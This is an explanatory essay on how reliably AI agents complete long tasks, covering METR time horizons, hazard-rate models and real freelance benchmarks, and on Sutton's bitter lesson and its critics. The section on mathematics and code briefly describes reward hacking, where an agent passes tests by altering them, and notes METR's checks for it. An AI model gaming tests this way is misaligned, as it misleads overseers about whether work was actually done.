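For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) read the records of about 30 failed attempts by each of two models, a 2023 version of GPT-4 and a newer one. The newer model was much better at adapting to its mistakes, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had already failed. Agents still struggled in messier settings that gave them no clear sign of whether a step had worked.

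Errors can also make later errors more likely. In IBM's speech recogniser, one wrong word made the next harder to recognise. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may fail even if it carries out every later step correctly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of business decision-making agents, reports that the risk of failure at each step rises as a task gets longer. It puts average reliability at 0.61 per step and projects success rates of 42 percent over 8 steps and 24 percent over 100. These projections can't come from multiplying 0.61 by itself for each step, since $0.61^8$ is about 2 percent. They would make sense as an average over agents of very different reliability, because a few nearly perfect ones would still finish long tasks.

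### Time horizons

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. It runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is one in two. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

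In the original study, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 percent horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time, was four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. Both doubled about every seven months, so agents were completing longer tasks and becoming more reliable at tasks of a given length. By November 2026, press reports such as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave a doubling time of four months.

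The table gives horizons for three models from METR's data, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last column is the 80 percent horizon calculated from the 50 percent one, assuming an agent's risk of failing stays constant throughout a task.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
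| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon grew 2.4-fold, while the 80 percent horizon grew only 1.4-fold. That would mean capability grew faster than reliability, but the estimates are rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours.

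Newer models have become too capable for the test to measure reliably. In May 2026, METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. The human times are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that systematic errors in the human times could make individual horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every variation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

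### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for METR's curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human minutes. Its success rate then halves with each additional stretch of length $T_{50}$, as a radioactive substance decays:

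$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

If an agent's risk of failure stays constant as it works, an agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work. Its 80 percent horizon, the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or about a third, of its 50 percent horizon. The 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth of the 50 percent one, and each further nine divides the horizon by about ten. Ord thought this pattern suggested that agents were not good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and on more than 20 percent of those that took 12 hours, well above what a constant risk would predict.

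The 80 percent horizons in the table are about a third to a half shorter than constant risk predicts for the first two models, and less than a third of the predicted length for Opus 4.6. In February 2026 Ord withdrew the idea, persuaded by Gus Hamilton's analysis of METR's data. Hamilton had used a formula with one more number, $k$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}.$$

The risk of failure is constant if $k$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1. Hamilton estimated $k$ at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With $k=0.6$, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours has an 80 percent horizon of about 109 minutes, compared with 232 minutes if the risk were constant.

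The effect is much larger at 99 percent, where constant risk gives this agent a horizon of about 10 minutes and $k=0.6$ gives 37 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and its 99 percent horizons are about 20 times longer. Ord therefore called these horizons "deeply uncertain" in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. METR does not publish them, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

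That uncertainty also affects forecasts of when agents will become very reliable. If horizons double every four months, the 99 percent horizon reaches any given length about two years after the 50 percent horizon with constant risk, and about three and a half years after it with $k=0.6$.

The falling risk may also come from averaging over easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30 percent chance for each hour of a hard one, and half of the tasks are hard. It succeeds on 60 percent of one-hour tasks, 45 percent of two-hour tasks and 38 percent of three-hour tasks. From these averages, its chance of surviving an hour seems to rise from 75 percent in the second hour to 84 percent in the third, even though its risk is constant on each kind of task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that even a perfectly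 measured horizon curve of the usual kinds can't rule out a risk that rises during a task.

Zhao then tested two open models on artificial tasks in which a program could check every step. In four experiments, he doubled the number of steps and compared accuracy on the steps that the short and long versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time, partly because the prompt had to include longer lists. The same step is therefore harder for a model in a longer task, so success on two-hour tasks is an unreliable guide to performance in the first two hours of a four-hour task.

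### Running the same task again

Repeated runs give more information than a single score. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60 percent of sets. He also cites an estimate that the task length at which an agent has a 50 percent chance of succeeding four times in a row is about 2.3 times shorter than the length at which it has a 50 percent chance of succeeding once. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the risk of failure were constant throughout a task.

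So agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. Retrying a failed task helps less than the simple formula predicts, but a company can find out which tasks an agent handles reliably by testing it several times on the company's own work.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines three kinds of consistency over repeated attempts at a task: getting the same result, taking a similar path, and using similar amounts of computing and money. An agent that approves an insurance claim on one run and rejects it on the next has poor outcome consistency, even if its average accuracy is high. Consistency is not enough on its own, since an agent that always fails is also consistent. In the study's tests, large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

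### Paid work

METR's main tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animated videos and data reports. Half of them had taken a professional more than about 11 hours. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether each agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. On 9 November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

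An average like this can make delegation worthwhile long before the agent is reliable. Suppose a project takes a professional 11 hours, checking the agent's version takes 2, and a failed attempt must be redone from scratch. At a 2.5 percent success rate, delegating takes $2 + 0.975\times 11 = 12.7$ hours of human work on average, more than doing the project by hand. Delegating saves time once the success rate exceeds $2/11$, or about 18 percent. At 41.3 percent it takes 8.5 hours, but if nobody checks the work, the client receives a substandard result nearly six times in ten.

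Mazeika and colleagues found that failed projects in 2025 often had corrupt or missing files, were incomplete or fell short of professional quality. Some were inconsistent, such as a house that looked different in each drawing. In a more recent test, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two had the highest scores on its index of AI benchmarks. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

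OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for the company's own researchers, who hand work to coding agents every day. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that agents failed on 21 percent of checks on training runs, 54 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models.

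In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used such figures to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. He extended METR's results to the best models of September 2026 and got an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. He calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. The figure for Google's internal work was about 9 minutes.

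Some of that gap may come from impossible requests. If a tenth of the tasks staff give an agent are impossible, it has to solve 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, and if a fifth are impossible, it has to solve all the others. An 80 percent horizon is therefore very sensitive to impossible requests. Naam's 26.7 hours is also an extrapolation from a different index. But the gap is so large that some of it is probably real, and METR's own researchers have found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

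### Why mathematics and code moved fastest

The fastest progress has come where a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a thousand tries give it about ten correct solutions to learn from, but a checker is needed to separate them from the roughly 990 failures.

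A checker also helps after training, because it can make a model reliable even when most of its attempts fail. A model that succeeds on 1 percent of independent attempts has a 99.3 percent chance ($1-0.99^{500}$) of producing at least one correct answer in 500 attempts, and the checker discards the incorrect ones.

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes a November 2026 result, with a Lean proof, about the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. For sixty years the best known methods needed about $n\log n$ operations for $n$ measurements. OpenAI proved that about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ are enough in the standard linear-circuit model, which allows only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, and that no method in that model can use fewer.

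Such a proof can have thousands of steps, and errors compound. A model that gets 99.9 percent of steps right would complete 10,000 in a row about once in 22,000 attempts. But Lean reports which step failed, so the model can repair that step and keep the others. People still have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one they meant.

Software comes with automated tests, but they cover only some of what matters. Code can pass every test and still be hard for the next programmer to change. An agent can also pass without doing the task, for example by altering the test. Researchers call this reward hacking, and METR's staff search its runs for it and correct the scores.

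METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", based mainly on a task of training a small language model quickly, where the result can be measured. Other work has no such score. For example, it takes months or years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, so a model can't practise making that choice thousands of times a day. The results of much legal and medical advice are delayed in the same way.

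METR's November 2026 update included tasks of this kind. Models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. They also had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of them useful.

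## Do the remaining hard cases need knowledge built in by people?

Language models have advanced fastest where a program can check their answers. For cases that no program can check, such as interpreting a police officer's gestures, developers can keep adding data and computing power or build some human knowledge into the system. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for relying on computing power in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin.

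### The bitter lesson, step by step

Sutton's argument starts from the falling price of computation. A research project lasts a few years, so researchers treat their computer's speed as fixed, and adding human knowledge of the problem is then nearly the only way to do better. This works at first and pleases the researchers, but the gains level off, and the added knowledge complicates the program, making it harder to improve with a bigger computer. Meanwhile computation gets much cheaper, and a simple program that searches through possibilities or learns from examples overtakes the complicated one. Sutton therefore wants researchers to build in methods of discovery and leave out what people have already discovered, including ideas about space, objects and symmetry.

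The price of computation has kept falling since 2019, but on a logarithmic scale this accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in the largest training runs. Most of the rest comes from bigger budgets, which can't triple every year indefinitely.

Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge stops helping rests on four examples. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. A position has about 35 legal moves, but a good search can skip so many replies that each extra move ahead takes only about $\sqrt{35}\approx 6$ times as much work. A computer a thousand times faster can search about four moves further ahead, counting each player's move separately. Deep Blue also contained a lot of chess knowledge, in thousands of features for judging positions that IBM's engineers had worked on with grandmasters. Deep Blue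 supports Sutton's argument about search, but he notes that learning played little part in it.

Go fits the essay better. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself and beat that version of AlphaGo 100 games to 0. But Go has rules that a program can simulate exactly and a final score that shows who won, and driving has neither. Even in Go, rare cases can defeat a strong learner. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat the superhuman program KataGo in 14 of 15 games by slowly encircling its stones, a plan that a human opponent would easily have noticed.

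Speech recognition followed Sutton's pattern more slowly than he implies. Harpy, which used a hand-written grammar, met ARPA's targets in 1976, and IBM's statistical recogniser still used a hand-made pronunciation dictionary in the 1980s.

Sutton concedes that successful vision networks keep convolution. People built into it the knowledge that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. AlexNet's first layer reuses its weights across the picture, so it needs only about 35,000 of them to turn a 224-by-224 colour image into 290,400 signals. Connecting every input to every output would take 44 billion weights.

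In 2020 a Google team tested whether this help lasts as the data grows. They cut pictures into small squares and gave them to a transformer, which has no convolution. After training on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, it did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size. After 300 million pictures it did as well or better. The built-in knowledge stopped helping once there was enough data, as Sutton predicted.

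### Did people's work disappear or move?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied a week after the essay appeared. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that learning had only moved people's work elsewhere, since they still design the architecture, choose the training procedure, and collect and label the examples. He gave the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in sunshine or shade. Brooks argued that people would be building in knowledge whether they programmed a stage that corrects colours for the lighting or labelled enough pictures for a network to learn the correction.

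Later evidence supports his view about data. In Patel and Han's experiments with small language models, better-chosen text saved more computing than better training recipes did. But some kinds of human work apply more widely than others. The transformer now handles text, pictures and speech, while XCON's rules applied only to one company's catalogue.

Brooks was too pessimistic about hardware. He cited computer architects who expected the time chips take to double their computing power to grow from one year to twenty, though computing prices kept falling. But his warning that the cost of training would shut out university departments came true.

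### Are language models an example of the lesson?

Many people cite the essay as a reason to build bigger language models, but Sutton is less sure. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models use massive computation but also put in a lot of human knowledge, because people wrote the text they learn from. He expected programs that learn from the results of their own actions to overtake them. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say and has no goal that would make one answer better than another.

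Patel suggested that a model trained on human text could be a starting point for learning by trial and error, since it already gets some answers right. Sutton replied that researchers could always have started with human knowledge, but that in practice this had always turned out badly. So far, results in mathematics support Patel's view. Models that learned first from human text and then from checked attempts have proved new theorems, and no program that learned from experience alone is known to have matched them. Sutton thinks mathematics is a special case, because finding a proof is a clear goal and needs no knowledge of the physical world. He also described the bitter lesson as an observation about one 70-year period that might not hold for the next 70 years.

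### Why critics expect learning to fall short

Critics of pure learning argue that real situations vary without limit, so every collection of examples has gaps, and that a learner is reliable only near the examples it has seen. If both claims are true, a system will always need explicit knowledge or reasoning to handle some hard cases.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI from the 1960s until his death in 2017, objected to forecasts based on early success. He called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", a phrase he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It means treating a first success as progress towards the final goal, as if climbing higher hills could get someone to the sky. Self-driving is a fair illustration, since a computer steered a car 98 percent of the way across America in 1995 but driverless taxis took another 25 years. Because the taxis did arrive, the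 fallacy is a reason to distrust a forecast but not to expect failure.

Examples alone can't settle a new case. Suppose five yes-or-no facts describe a situation, so there are $2^5 = 32$ possible situations, and a learner has seen the right answer for 20 of them. There are $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ rules that agree with all 20 examples, one for each way to fill in the other 12 answers. For any unseen situation, half of these rules give "yes" and half give "no", so the learner must prefer some rules to others before it sees any data.

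Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, saw this as a serious problem for neural networks. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), they pointed out that designers choose an architecture that excludes the generalisations they don't want. The network then reflects the designer's intelligence in one context but lacks the common sense to adapt to others. The brothers suspected that a network might need a humanlike body, with needs and emotions, to share people's sense of what is reasonable.

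Dreyfus and Dreyfus were equally critical of people who wrote rules. A child learns how liquids and solids behave by playing with them for years, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought there might be no theory of everyday physics for anyone to write down. Their argument counts against Cyc as much as against neural networks. Language models have since weakened their point about bodies, because the models generalise in ways people find reasonable across a huge range of subjects. The preference a learner needs can be very general, such as a preference for simple patterns, and does not have to be about stop signs.

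Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do badly on cases unlike their training data. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discusses a model with two billion parameters that had trained on 50 million arithmetic records and still got many long multiplications wrong. There are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so even if every record had covered a different pair, the records would have included less than 1 percent of them. The model had to learn the procedure to get the rest right, whereas a pocket calculator gets them all right because the procedure is built in.

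### Joining Cyc to a language model

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Marcus and Douglas Lenat, Cyc's founder, proposed combining the two approaches. They listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI needs, such as explaining its reasoning, revising its beliefs and knowing what it doesn't know. Language models of the time lacked most of these abilities. For example, ChatGPT told Lenat and Marcus that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it.

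Cyc reasons from written rules. For example, it can infer that a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. It has rules stating that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, that a loved one's achievement makes people happy, that a first step is an achievement, and that happy people smile. Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction. It can then print every step as its explanation.

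The logic is sound, but each rule is true only most of the time. If six rules each hold in 95 percent of cases, and their exceptions are independent, all six hold only about 74 percent of the time ($0.95^6 \approx 0.74$). Lenat and Marcus accept that long chains can go wrong, and Cyc weighs arguments for and against an answer, preferring specific ones to general ones. But people still have to write down the exceptions, which also include many rare cases.

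Lenat's team wrote Cyc's reasoning programs by hand, as well as its rules. Its general reasoning program had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so the team quietly switched it off about ten years before the paper. More than 1,100 specialised programs do the reasoning instead, including one that balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team interviewed experts about their shortcuts and often wrote another program.

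Lenat and Marcus suggested that Cyc could reject a language model's false statements, produce common-sense sentences for its training, draw new conclusions from a conversation and explain answers. The language model would translate English into Cyc's logic. When the Cyc team tried this with GPT-3, on a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris, the translation looked nearly right but treated the date, instead of "you", as what touched the object. Newer models would probably do much better.

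The paper proposes these combinations without measuring whether they beat a language model alone. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) agrees that language models are brittle, but suggests that Cyc's ideas failed to spread because the system is closed. Researchers outside the company therefore can't easily make that comparison.

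### How far can learners go beyond their examples?

New mathematics is the strongest evidence against the claim that learners are dependable only near their training data. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. No training text had contained a proof before then. A critic can answer that a proof combines familiar steps in a new way, but a construction worker holding a stop sign is also a new combination of familiar things. If every such combination counts as "near" the training data, the claim excludes very little.

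The critics have a better case on dependability. A model that finds one proof after hundreds of failures has gone far beyond its examples, but a self-driving car can't discard its failed attempts. KataGo's defeats and Waymo's closed-lane incidents are failures of dependability.

Results on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar give some support to building in knowledge. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with hand-written basic pattern-matchers and no neural network. It was built for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. The program solved 13.33 percent of the public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural program that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard, and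 Case and Danger concluded that the combination beats either part. But two programs that fail on different puzzles will often do better together, whatever their design. The contest also limits computing power, and Sutton would expect built-in knowledge to help under such limits.

### The record of the critics' predictions

Some of the critics' predictions are specific enough to check. The earliest is Dreyfus's argument that an arm controlled by a digital computer could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, according to his opponent Papert (1968), who mocked him for it in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*.

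Marcus publishes forecasts every year and scores them. In *Review of past predictions*, he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because OpenAI raised far more money than he expected. For 2025, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence forecasts as correct. Several were safe, such as the forecast that AI would replace less than a tenth of the workforce that year.

| Prediction | Outcome |
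|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1967: a computer-controlled arm is too slow for ping-pong | Failed. A Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 matches against people in 2024 |
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988: written rules will probably not capture common sense | Held, judging by Cyc |
| Lenat, 1995: word statistics can't settle which "pen" a sentence means | Failed |
| Marcus, 2022: adding scale will bring diminishing returns | Held for predicting text, failed for ability at tasks |
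| Marcus, 2023: no amount of data will teach language models to understand multiplication | No agreed test of "understand", but the wider doubt about mathematics failed |
| Marcus, 2025: invented facts and unreliable agents will persist that year | Held |

Each extra trillion training tokens lowers a model's loss by less than the one before, as the scaling laws predict. But these diminishing returns have not stalled progress on practical work, as the best agent's success rate on real freelance projects rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

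A bet with a fixed deadline will provide a cleaner test. In December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, listed ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film, writing a legal brief without invented cases and turning published proofs into a form that a program can check. Brundage bet $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000 that AI would manage eight of them by the end of 2027. Those odds are fair only for someone at least 91 percent sure of winning. Marcus also forecast that no system would solve more than four by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* judged his forecast correct.

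### Built-in knowledge and built-in checks

Systems that combine learning with hand-written parts are now common, and both sides of the debate claim their successes. The hand-written part can be knowledge that supplies all or part of an answer, or a check that only tests whether an answer is acceptable. For example, finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 do.

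| System | Knowledge written by people | Check written by people | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with the proof language Lean | Library of definitions and theorems | Rules for verifying each step | How to find a proof |
| Language model with a calculator | Rules of arithmetic | None | When to use it and what to enter |
| Language model with web search | The pages it finds | None | What to look for and which page to trust |
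| AlphaGo Zero | Rules of Go | Final score | How to play |
| Driverless car with safety rules | Street maps, traffic law | Safe distances | Recognising objects, predicting movement |

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, emphasised that the proof relied on months of guidance from Alpöge, on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more had written. He doubted that the method would carry over to biology or business, and compared it to Deep Blue, whose success did not spread far beyond chess. The comparison suits Lean and mathlib, which serve only mathematics, better than it suits Claude, which also writes software and summarises contracts.

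Mathlib is a large body of built-in knowledge, but Lean has verified every theorem in it, whereas Cyc's engineers had to judge each rule by eye. A prover could in principle rediscover the theorems with more computing power, but it would still need the definitions, because they determine what the statement to be proved means. When OpenAI published its mathematics results in October 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that the company had described neither the architecture nor the failure rate. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the results were a step towards general ability or a clever use of Lean.

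In driving, the safety rule is a check. Mobileye's formula for following distance, slightly simplified, is

$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{u^2}{2B}.$$

Here $v$ is the rear car's speed, $\rho$ its reaction time and $b$ the braking it can be sure of, while $u$ is the front car's speed and $B$ the hardest it might brake. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the rear car takes half a second to react, and $b$ and $B$ are 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is $15 + 112.5 - 56.25$, or about 71 metres. The formula applies to every car on every straight road, so nobody has to list cases. But it works only if the car has detected what is in front of it, and it doesn't cover an officer holding back traffic.

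Waymo's trouble with school buses suggests that a system may fail to apply knowledge that people have written into it, particularly when a learned part decides whether the rule fits the scene.

Checks also don't remove the need for human knowledge in the most open-ended hard cases. Testing whether an obituary is fair, or whether a driver should follow a confusing gesture, takes much the same knowledge as doing the job well. The developer must either write that knowledge into the check or pay people to judge examples, which Brooks would count as the same thing.

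### Which results would count for each side?

The most informative experiment would remove a hand-written part from a system, add data and computing power, and measure whether the system catches up with the original. It would support Sutton's view if a prover with Lean's basic rules and a theorem's definitions, but no library of earlier results, could eventually prove as much as one with mathlib. It would support his view more strongly if a driverless car without detailed maps or safety formulas matched Waymo's injury record on the same streets and also stopped reliably for school buses. Sutton made a stronger claim in 2025. To support that one, a program that learns from its own experience would have to overtake models trained on human text.

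To support Lenat and Marcus, hand-written knowledge would have to keep its advantage as systems grow. A fair test would compare a language model with a copy joined to a body of hand-written knowledge, give both the same computing budget, and collect the hard cases only after both were finished. Cases that the rule-writers had already seen would prove little, as DEC found when XCON moved from test orders to the factory. If the hybrid's lead shrank with each larger model, as convolution's did in vision, the result would favour Sutton even if the hybrid was ahead at every size tested.
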